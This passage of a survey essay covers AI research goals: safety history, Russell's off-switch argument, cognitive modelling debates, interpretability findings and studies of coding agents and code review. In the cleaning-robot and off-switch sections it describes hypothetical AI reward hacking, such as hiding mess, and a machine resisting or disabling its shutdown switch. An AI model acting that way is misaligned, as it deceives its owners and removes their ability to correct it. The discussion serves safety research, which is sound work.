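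*Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (December 1984), a draft filed under the initials JMC and so probably McCarthy's, uses the group's name for a very different organisation. It proposes that computer professionals look for ways to improve society with computers and then argue for them. The first idea on its list is to stop people practising with bogus medical and legal degrees. The draft treats human benefit as an aim in itself rather than a reason for doing something else. But it ends with a note to emphasise applications that need no new technology, and such work would have involved little AI research.

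### How the warnings became research problems

For years, much of the thinking about loss of control took place outside universities. The Singularity Institute, one of the groups involved, argued that the more plausible danger was that AI systems would be indifferent to people and use up resources people need to survive. It considered them unlikely to rebel out of resentment.

The field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), responded to such fears in 2008. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel was asked to consider the possible loss of human control, along with legal and ethical problems, and judge whether researchers needed guidelines. Its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the California conference centre where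 biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975.

In their interim report, Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Its members still saw value in more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. Researchers could accept this modest recommendation much more easily than Weizenbaum's, because it gave them new work without requiring them to stop anything.

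Supporters of that idea soon became more numerous and better funded. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks to humanity's existence, held a conference in Puerto Rico with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. CRASSH, a humanities research centre at the same university, reports that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn paid for the conference. An open letter followed on 11 January. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) reports that the signatories thought it timely to study how to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable.

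*Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), in the version printed in *AI Magazine*, lists ten authors, including three members of the earlier AAAI panel and all three founders of DeepMind, a company that was trying to build AGI. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists Peter Norvig among the first signatories, together with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superhuman machines from outside the field. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) now reports 11,251 signatures.

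Signing the letter didn't commit anyone to anything, so the money that followed probably mattered more. Four days after the letter appeared, Elon Musk announced $10 million for research grants to carry it out, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. A longer document described the research that the signatories had in mind. Some of it was for economists and lawyers, while computer scientists were to work on four problems: whether a system meets its specification, whether the specification is what people want, whether outsiders can tamper with the system, and whether people can correct it once it is running. Wiener's bottle factory is an example of the second problem, because it does exactly what was specified but the specification is wrong.

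In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, proposed a more detailed programme in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They were concerned with accidents in systems that use machine learning, in which a program improves by learning from data or from trial and error. Many such programs learn to increase a number called a reward, which is supposed to measure how well they are doing. The paper explains five problems with the example of a cleaning robot:

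- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, and its reward doesn't mention vases.
- Reward hacking: if the robot gets its reward for seeing no mess, it can cover the mess up or stop looking.
- Scalable oversight: the owner can't answer a question about every object on the floor, so the robot has to learn from a few answers that it may throw away sweet wrappers but not phones.
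- Safe exploration: the robot should try out different ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments for each problem, many of them in small simulated worlds. A graduate student could now get a result in safety research without having an opinion about whether machines will take control. That probably did more than any declaration to make safety a research goal. The programme is narrow, though. The paper excludes misuse, so a cleaning robot free of all five problems could still be used to remove evidence of a burglary. It also doesn't cover whether the robot benefits anyone.

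In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute convened researchers at Asilomar, where they adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of the participants. Under the first, the goal of AI research should be to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Taken literally, this is demanding because it makes benefit the aim of the whole field, but it was probably easy to support because it doesn't define benefit or specify who should check for it. Some conferences later began to ask authors for a statement of their work's likely effects on society. The principle also has no obvious place for the science goal. Newell and Simon built the General Problem Solver to explain how people reason, and it would have served that purpose equally well without benefiting anyone.

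### Russell's case against the standard aim

Stuart Russell, the first author listed on the 2015 letter, thinks the field's definition of success is wrong, so adding a new branch of safety research is not enough. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve that objective. Generations of students had learned a version of this model, called "acting rationally", from the textbook he wrote with Norvig.

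He objects that people can't write down everything they want, and that the omissions become more dangerous as machines become more capable. A weak machine with a badly chosen objective wastes some time, but a strong one may achieve the objective in a way its designers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. AAAI (2025), in a report chapter on ethics and safety chaired by Russell and Vincent Conitzer, calls this the "King Midas problem", after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat. The chapter adds that staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any objective, so a machine could resist being switched off simply because it can't finish its task once it is off.

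Russell proposes instead a machine that aims to give people what they want but is uncertain what they want. It treats their behaviour, including reaching for the off switch, as evidence about their preferences. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell analysed a simple case of this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

Suppose a robot is considering an action that would be worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.7 and −30 with probability 0.3. It has three options:

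- Act immediately. The average result is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−30) = 7 − 9 = −2.
- Switch itself off. The result is 0.
- Propose the action and let the owner decide. If she knows its value, she will allow it when it is worth +10 and switch the robot off when it is worth −30. The average result is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The robot does best by letting its owner decide whether to switch it off. If *u* is the unknown value of the action, deferring to the owner yields the average of max(*u*, 0). This is at least as high as the expected value of either acting or switching off, and higher than both if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot built on the standard model, with an objective that values the action at +10, has no reason to wait for the owner's decision. If it expects that its owner might stop it, it has a reason to disable the switch.

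This result assumes that the robot aims at the owner's benefit, that asking her has no drawbacks, and that she knows what the action is worth and chooses accordingly. Deferring can still be better than switching off if she sometimes errs. If she chooses wrongly with probability *e* in either case, deferring is worth 7 − 16*e*, which is better than switching off as long as she is wrong less than about 44 percent of the time. But her judgement is less useful when the robot is confident. If it assigns the good outcome a probability of 0.99, acting immediately yields 9.6 on average, and deferring is better only if she errs less than 3 percent of the time.

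Critics mainly object that the robot defers only while it is uncertain, and it may become certain of something false. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) constructs cases where a programmer's mistake about what people might want removes the robot's reason to obey. If the designers in the example had overlooked the possibility of −30, the robot would expect +10 from acting and would learn nothing from the owner's attempt to stop it. Carey wanted obedience to a shutdown command to depend on something much smaller that engineers could verify, such as a single component.

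Russell answers that designers should give the machine initial beliefs broad enough not to rule out what people really want. This is easier than writing down the right objective, because people's real preferences only have to be among the possibilities the machine considers. But designers still have to avoid omissions, which Russell says they can't do when they write objectives. The example also has only one owner. Russell and Conitzer list as open questions how a machine should take everyone's interests into account and whether it should help people who wish to harm others.

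### Why ethics and safety became separate communities

People who worry about AI's effects mostly belong to one of two groups, AI ethics and AI safety. In popular descriptions, ethics researchers study present harms, such as discrimination, and safety researchers study future ones, such as human extinction. AAAI explains the separation partly by the field's history. After the "winters" that followed broken promises, AI researchers learned not to speculate about the future, and many people in machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". Philosophers such as Bostrom speculated instead. The people who took this speculation seriously therefore formed a community that clashed with the habits of academic AI. Those who studied existing systems got somewhat more support from universities and founded conferences such as AI, Ethics, and Society and the one on Fairness, Accountability,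 and Transparency.

In the well-known ethics study *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. An overall accuracy score would have hidden this difference. Such research is closer to the human-benefit goal than most of the safety research described above, because it measures how a system treats different groups of people.

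Some ethics researchers suspect that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem important and to distract from harm they are already causing. Russell and Conitzer question whether a company benefits from telling people that its technology will end humanity. They concede that talk of inevitable catastrophe could prevent an effective response, and that immediate harms deserve attention. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of current AI, said in 2023 that being overtaken by more intelligent machines was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, although he thought those needed urgent attention too.

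Russell and Conitzer consider the division between AI ethics and AI safety misleading. A self-driving car that runs over a pedestrian is a safety problem today, and building a machine with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be unethical. A recommendation system that gradually leads its users to believe conspiracy theories raises both ethical and safety concerns. The two communities have also worked together, for example to oppose lethal autonomous weapons.

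They add that recent progress has brought the subjects closer. Alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend, used to be a topic for speculation. Developers now work on it in products people use, with methods the chapter calls extremely brittle. The older problems have also become worse. Scammers can use AI to change their faces during live video calls with victims. When researchers reversed the sign in a program for finding safe drug molecules, it produced highly toxic ones.

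These examples show that harms don't divide neatly into ethics and safety, but they don't settle which work should come first, which is much of what the two communities disagree about. A funder with one grant has to choose between testing a hiring program for discrimination and studying whether a future system would resist being switched off. Most of the AAAI members who answered the report's survey questions on the subject wanted the communities to coordinate better. In February 2025, about 700 people attended the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell helped to found.

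## Does building AI still help to explain intelligence?

A system can help people and do no harm without explaining anything about intelligence. The researchers who wanted an explanation argued that building programs would give them one. A theory in words, such as "people solve problems by breaking them into smaller ones", leaves out a great deal that its author may not notice. Writing the theory as a program exposes these gaps, because the computer needs an instruction for every step. If the finished program does the task, the theory describes at least one way a mind could do it. If the program fails, the researcher can find the step that went wrong and revise the theory.

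*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes a version of this argument that Wendy Lehnert published in the late 1970s. Lehnert doubted that any laboratory experiment could explain how people answer a question as simple as "What's your name?" She proposed writing a program that models the process and seeing where it breaks down. She was interested in the failures caused by a problem the theory had overlooked.

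The standard objection is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. One person might sort a hand of cards by repeatedly comparing neighbours and swapping them (bubble sort), and another by inserting each card into its place among those already sorted (insertion sort), but both end up with the same hand. Checkers programs also reach similar behaviour by different methods. According to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote his program in the 1950s partly to find out how people play and learn. His program worked towards goals and subgoals, whereas Chinook, a later program of world-champion strength, relied on a vast store of positions and, like Deep Blue, on fast search.

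Researchers can narrow the possibilities by recording steps and timing as well as the final answer. Given ten cards already in order, a basic bubble sort still makes 45 comparisons, while insertion sort makes 9. A person who finishes much faster when the cards are nearly sorted is therefore probably not using the basic bubble sort. Newell and Simon compared their program's steps with those of human subjects for a similar reason. But any finite set of observations fits more than one theory, so a match in steps and timing can't prove that the program and the person work alike.

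### Chomsky and Norvig on prediction

By 2011 the most successful language programs estimated from large collections of text which words tend to occur together, and didn't express anyone's theory of the mind. At a symposium at MIT that year, the linguist Noam Chomsky complained that researchers who worked this way had adopted a notion of success new in the history of science, "approximating unanalyzed data". Russell's co-author Peter Norvig replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He took Chomsky to mean that accurate description without explanatory principles is like collecting butterflies, that nobody gains insight from a model with billions of adjustable numbers, and that people don't choose their words by consulting a table of probabilities.

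Norvig's best evidence concerns what statistical models can do. In 1957 Chomsky pointed out that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although English speakers had never come across either. He presented this as a problem for models based on how often words occur together. Norvig trained a crude model of that kind on books published between 1800 and 1954, and it rated the grammatical order about 10,000 times more probable. This shows that such a model can tell the two apart, though people may do so in some other way.

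Chomsky had a stronger argument. A speaker of English knows that "I never, ever, ever fiddle" is right and "I never, ever, ever fiddles" is wrong, however many times "ever" appears. A model that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words can't use "I" to choose the verb if too many words separate them. Norvig accepts this but says that it applies only to that type of model, and that many others have appeared since 1957.

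They also disagreed about what an explanation adds. Norvig considers the number of handshakes when *n* Supreme Court justices all shake hands with one another. You can calculate it as *n*(*n* − 1)/2 or look it up in a table that runs from 0 to 9 justices. He calls the formula and the table the same theory because they agree on every possible case, but allows that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a tenth justice. That concession seems to help Chomsky more than Norvig intended. The formula follows from the fact that each pair shakes hands once, so it also gives the answer for ten justices, 45, which isn't in the table. But a neat principle can be wrong. Norvig found "cie" almost three times as often as "cei" in a trillion words of English text, despite the spelling rule "I before E except after C".

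Norvig claims only that engineering success is evidence of a good scientific model, not proof of one. If a model handles cases unlike those it learned from, it has probably captured some of the regularity behind them, even if nobody can yet say what that regularity is. *The New Associationism* (2026) makes a similarly modest case for using today's AI as a model of human learning. It concedes that these systems train on vastly more data than any person does, use learning methods with no known counterpart in biology, and fail in ways that people don't. But psychologists lack a well-developed theory of how human learning works, so a flawed model may still be useful. The lack of a theory is a good reason to investigate whether these systems learn as people do, but it isn't evidence that they do.

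### A disputed proof

Bender (2022) observed in *Introduction to topiCS Volume 14, Issue 4* that AI had been withdrawing from cognitive science, a field it had helped to found. Van Rooij and colleagues want AI to return, but only as a theoretical tool. They reject what they call "makeism", the belief that people can build human-like cognition and that building it is enough to explain it. They want theorists instead to define an ability as a mathematical problem and work out what solving it requires. If a theory of planning implies calculations that no brain could finish in a realistic time, theorists can discover this without building a planner, and must then revise the theory.

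They also offer a proof that engineers can't build human-like cognition by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many perfect examples as she likes from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, present or future, to find a program *A* of limited size such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n)

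Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*(*s*) is the set of those a human might show in situation *s*, and *n* measures how complex the situations are. The fraction |B(s)|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is one a human might show, and ε(*n*) is the small margin by which the program has to beat that chance. If there are two possible behaviours and a human might show only one of them, the program has to be right slightly more than half the time. Dr. Ingenia's method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

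Van Rooij and colleagues claim that no method can do this in an amount of time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. Like Lighthill's combinatorial explosion, faster growth would put realistic situations out of reach. They argue by contradiction:

1. They start from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random examples of an input *x* with an answer *y*, which is 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts *y* perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable.
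2. They suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
3. They give her method the examples from the puzzle, as if *x* were a situation and *y* a behaviour. They run it several times, test each resulting program on new examples and keep the best.
4. If that program beats chance, the answer to the puzzle is "perfect", and otherwise it is "chance". Her method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method exists.

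In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the mistake in the third step. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to learn human behaviour, whereas the examples in the puzzle can follow any pattern a computer can generate efficiently. Van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that human behaviour includes such patterns. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. A method could exploit that structure and still fail on Hirahara's puzzle.

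Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that programs can already learn. If one replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same steps "prove" that no program can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, though programs have done so since 2012. The steps would even rule out learning to separate dark pictures from bright ones.

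This objection defeats the proof as published. It leaves only the long-known result that no method can efficiently learn every pattern an efficient program could produce. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn even for a method whose built-in assumptions suit it.

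The proposal to use AI as a theoretical tool doesn't depend on the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that AI systems look human only in lax tests and that rigorous tests show them to be "decoys". Without the proof, this claim is empirical, and researchers have to check it one system at a time.

### Centaur

Centaur, a model built to predict what people choose in psychology experiments, is a good case to check. Binz, Akata and colleagues described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They collected 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 participants made 10.7 million choices, and wrote them out as text. In one, a participant repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and sees how many points it gives. The researchers then further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts, scoring it only on its predictions of the human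 choices. The training took about five days on one processor.

The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by averaging −ln *p* over these participants' choices, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the person actually did. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every actual choice a probability of one half would score 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised psychological models 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 percent. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

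Centaur also did well on some experiments it hadn't been trained on. When one task had three options instead of two, it scored 0.42, where lower is better and guessing gives 1.10. A specialised model scored 0.98. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on a study in which people predicted the moves of human or artificial players. Like the people in the original study, Centaur did much better with human players (64 percent correct) than with artificial ones (35 percent). Shared weaknesses like this are better evidence that a system resembles people than a high score is, since a system can score well for reasons that have nothing to do with people.

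Van Rooij and colleagues had objected to treating AI systems as models of cognition a month before Binz and colleagues submitted their paper. They argued that a close match in behaviour doesn't show what process produces it. This objection applies to Centaur, because nobody can explain human choice by inspecting its 70 billion parameters. The comparison with the specialised models is also uneven. Psychologists accept a worse fit from those models so that each of their few parameters stands for something, such as how much a person dislikes losses. Llama's training text also probably included discussions of well-known experiments, which may have given it an advantage.

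Binz and colleagues' most interesting result comes from using Centaur to improve a theory, though they don't present Centaur itself as a finished one. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formal rule, then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule didn't, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which predicted the choices about as well as Centaur did and which a person could understand. Both Chomsky and Norvig ought to welcome this use of an opaque model to measure how much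 a good explanation should be able to predict.

### Looking inside a language model

The objection about mechanisms has less force when the thing to be explained is the AI system itself. Researchers can read every number inside a language model, change some of them and run it again on the same input, which nobody can do with a brain. Interpretability research uses this access to find out how a trained system produces its answers. (Developers also use it to look for dangerous behaviour.)

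An ambitious example is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's work is done unconsciously by specialised processes, and a person becomes aware of information when the brain broadcasts it to many of them at once. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether Claude has a small set of internal representations that plays a similar part.

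A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens. It represents each as a long list of numbers, a vector, and updates it through a series of layers before producing the next token. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a slight change to the vector *h* at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same position *t* in the text and at later positions *t*′. They then averaged over 1,000 passages:

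J = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(layer, t), for t′ ≥ t

Averaging removes effects specific to one passage. A tool called the Jacobian lens applies *J* to a vector and converts the result into scores for words. This gives a list of words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to produce, whether or not it produces them this time. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

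To test whether the word "spider" helped produce the answer or was only a by-product, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component of the vector with "ant" and left the rest alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the answer matching the new word in 70 percent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

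They then tested two other explanations. One was that the "spider" component already contained a trace of "8". Exchanging the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than exchanging the numbers, whereas this explanation predicts that both would take effect at the same depth. The other was that any part of the model's representation of a spider would have worked equally well. They obtained representations of such unspoken concepts by another method and split each into the part that the lens picks out and the rest. The lens part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variation, yet exchanging it changed the answer in 61 percent of trials. Exchanging the rest changed the answer in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when they prevented the lens part from changing in response.

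In another experiment, they gave the model Spanish passages and replaced an internal representation of "Spanish" with one of "French". The model said the passages were in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language, but it continued the passages in fluent Spanish. It evidently used one representation of the language to answer questions and others to write.

These findings about Claude are causal and fairly strong, but the lens misses a good deal because it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. When Gurnee and colleagues tried the same exchange across different questions, such as a country's capital, language and continent, it succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength.

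The findings don't show that human minds work this way. Gurnee and colleagues point out that Claude has no clearly separate specialised processes, and that the broadcasting they found happens in a single pass through the layers, whereas in the theory the brain uses recurrent loops. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. The work does suggest that a system can have several functions of a workspace without the brain's loops, which contributes to the study of possible minds that Sloman wanted. It is weaker evidence that intelligence in general needs a workspace, because some of the resemblance may come from Claude's training on human writing.

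Some outsiders have examined the work. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces several invited experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that the report was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their queries. Their questions may well have improved it, but independent replication would be more convincing. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, makes a start by reproducing a small example on a model anyone can download.

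### Demonstrations and tests

An engineering demonstration shows that a system can do something, while a hypothesis test checks whether a claim about how or why it does so is false. Researchers confuse the two when they attribute a higher score to some feature of the system, as if the score had tested that explanation. Benchmarks, which began as a way for funders to compare systems, make this mistake easy. Van Rooij and colleagues quote Abeba Birhane and others, who complain that researchers use words such as "success" and "progress" as synonyms for performance.

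The choice of score can even create the effect that a paper sets out to explain. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and accuracy on each step rises steadily with model size, from 50 to 70 to 90 percent. If the researcher counts only perfect answers, the score goes from 0.1 to 3 to 35 percent, and the largest model seems to have suddenly acquired an ability.

Exploration without a hypothesis is still valuable, and it often leads to hypotheses. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and made it begin its reply by claiming to have noticed one. Its most likely answer was "elephant". They saw that the lens had also shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question, and guessed that the model was basing its report on what the lens detects. To test this, they inserted other concepts, such as lightning, and the model reported them in most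 trials.

In a stricter test, researchers would write down their prediction, their analysis and the result that would count against the prediction before collecting any data. They would also name a rival explanation that predicts something different, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the trace of "8". They should fix the analysis in advance because they could vary it in so many ways. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, used 10, 16 or 25 lens components in different experiments, and call the number somewhat arbitrary. Similarly, the Centaur project's rule about expert ratings needs testing on new participants because the researchers revised it after looking at the choices it had missed.

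The claim must also be one that could turn out false. Gurnee and colleagues predicted that the model would need the representations their lens finds for flexible reasoning but not for automatic tasks. They admit that it isn't always obvious beforehand which tasks will need these representations, and suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't. With that definition, no experiment could refute the prediction about automatic tasks. To test it, researchers would first have to decide which tasks are automatic on other grounds, for example by finding out what people can do while distracted, and then make the exchanges in the model.

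## Do successful AI products benefit people?

Researchers can test a theory of intelligence in a laboratory, but to learn whether an AI system benefits people they have to follow it into use. A technical advance must get through several steps before anyone is better off. Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, gives the example of a program that warns doctors when a baby is short of oxygen during birth. Its developers found that it could have detected half of such cases early enough to intervene, with a false positive rate of 7.5 percent. The steps from that result to a benefit are:

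1. A better method: the program has to recognise the danger more reliably than existing methods do. It fails here if it works only on the recordings its developers used.
2. A working product: it has to cope with poor signals on a busy ward without sounding too many alarms. If 2 births in 1,000 involve a dangerous lack of oxygen, 1,000 births will bring one correct warning and about 75 false ones.
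3. Adoption: hospitals have to buy it, and staff have to respond. After 75 false alarms they may ignore the next one.
4. A changed outcome: fewer babies have to suffer brain damage. That won't happen if staff would have noticed the problem anyway.
5. Distribution: the gains and harms fall on particular people. Some babies escape injury, while some mothers have an operation they didn't need because of a false alarm.

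People often mistake evidence about one step for evidence about a later one. Revenue, for instance, shows that customers adopted a product, but a hospital can pay for an alarm that its staff ignore.

### What the scores left out

Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, complained that most machine learning research stopped at the first step. She surveyed 152 papers from a leading conference held in 2011. Of these, 148 included experiments, but only one interpreted its results in the context of the subject the data came from. Thirty-four used only artificial data or standard datasets from an archive at the University of California, Irvine. Researchers had competed for years to classify the archive's irises and mushrooms, but Wagstaff saw no effect on botany or mycology.

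She also objected to treating a percentage as if it meant the same thing for every task. An accuracy of 80 percent might be enough for a botanist sorting irises, but someone who intends to eat a mushroom needs at least 99 percent. A program's average accuracy across both tasks is therefore a poor measure of its usefulness. Conferences made this worse by rewarding new algorithms and theoretical analysis, while researchers got little credit for working out what problem to solve or persuading anyone to use the solution.

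Wagstaff wanted papers to report money, time or lives saved where possible, and suggested publishing comments from experts outside machine learning alongside them. She set the field six challenges, including saving $100 million through better decisions, saving one life through a recommended diagnosis, preventing a war through good translation, and raising a country's Human Development Index (a measure of health, education and income) by 10 percent. None of them requires a machine to perform as well as people. She pointed out that a neighbour who runs to fetch the doctor for a sick child doesn't need Olympic speed. Some of the challenges would be very hard to verify, because a country's index changes for many reasons and nobody can easily show that translation software prevented a war.

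Adoption has changed most since 2012. Wagstaff repeated a saying that machine learning solutions came "packaged in a Ph.D.", because it took an expert to apply and maintain them. People can now type a request in ordinary language. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly half of US workers had adopted AI. Benchmarks have also moved closer to paid work. On a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks, AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time. This is much more informative than a test of classifying irises, but it still measures the quality of the work rather than its effect on the person who relies on it.

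### Shneiderman's four pairs

Shneiderman thinks things go wrong earlier, when designers take a person as their model for a product. His four design conflicts each set a humanlike design against an alternative that he prefers. In an essay also called *Human-Centered AI*, he gives examples of all of them:

- Agent or tool: in 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of MIT, who wanted software agents that would take the initiative because they knew the user's interests. He prefers something like a digital camera, which contains a lot of AI but lets users take the picture they want.
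- Teammate or remotely operated device: a surgical device can extend a surgeon's abilities without behaving like a colleague.
- Autonomous or supervised system: instead of self-driving cars he wants "safety-first cars", which help drivers avoid collisions, together with highway control centres modelled on air traffic control.
- Humanoid or appliance: an older person could have a robot to clear the table, but a small dishwasher built into the table would leave them able to do the job themselves.

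His main argument is that people are responsible for what happens when they use a machine, so they need to be able to anticipate what it will do. He also expected the market to favor this approach, predicting that future technologies would more likely be "supertools and active appliances" than teammates. He noted that online courses that let students chart their own progress had already replaced tutoring programs with chatty, humanlike characters.

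The prediction about the market has held up poorly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because chatbots imitate human conversation and people adopted them very quickly. Shneiderman could reply that a chatbot is still a tool if the user asks the questions and decides what to do with the answers. That defence is weaker for agents, which carry out a task over many steps without asking for approval at each one. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), the first coding assistant with such abilities appeared in 2024, and nearly all the major AI providers had released a coding agent by spring 2025.

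Programming also allows a rough comparison of the designs. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They counted commits, the small bundles of changes that programmers record as they work. Autocomplete, which suggests code for the programmer to accept or reject, raised commits by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. Autocomplete is close to Shneiderman's idea of a supertool, but the more autonomous products added more. (Chatbots and coding agents have no bodies, so they reveal little about humanoids and appliances.)

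### Who checks the agents' work?

Shneiderman also cared whether people stayed in control, and the evidence supports him better on that point. Programmers normally submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. In data covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, the average number of pull requests per active developer per month more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

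Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output with the same person's earlier output, and allowed for whatever affected everybody in a given month:

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + level for that month + effect of adopting AI + effect of accumulated use

By April 2026 the last two terms added up to 0.38. The outcome is a logarithm, so AI multiplied output by e^0.38, or 1.46. Adoption alone accounted for 0.11 of the 0.38, which is an increase in output of about 12 percent, and the rest came with continued use.

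The main estimate is 1.46, but developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the true effect could be quite different. Two methods that compared adopters only with developers who hadn't yet started gave average effects of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The company also paid for AI tools without setting limits, so its gains are probably larger than most companies could expect.

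The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers still supervised the agents in principle, but they increasingly approved changes without comment or left the review to another program. A company can thus end up with a largely autonomous system without having decided to build one, because its supervisors run out of time.

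Other studies suggest that this company isn't unusual. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review, and that the people involved often steer the agent instead of reviewing its code independently. It also cites Zhong and colleagues, who examined 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, though AI-authored changes took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merging.

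None of this visibly damaged the code. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are reasonable checks for a sudden collapse in quality, but they would miss code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, or a feature that no customer wanted.

### From code to users

Demirer and colleagues followed the software further. Their main difficulty was that programmers may adopt a new tool just before a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To address this, they matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. They also ran the same analysis on a paid GitHub subscription with no AI features. Activity rose when people subscribed but soon returned to normal, whereas the increases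 after people adopted AI tools lasted for the 30 weeks of the study.

The gains shrank at each stage of production. Agents that worked alongside programmers raised the number of changed lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent, and releases (the finished versions that users can install) by 20 percent. For all the tools combined, the 180 percent rise in commits corresponded to about 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases.

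Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage, *X*, with human work, *H*. Both equal 1 before AI arrives. With the values that best fit the data on autocomplete, the output of a stage is

Y = (0.75·X⁻³ + 0.25·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

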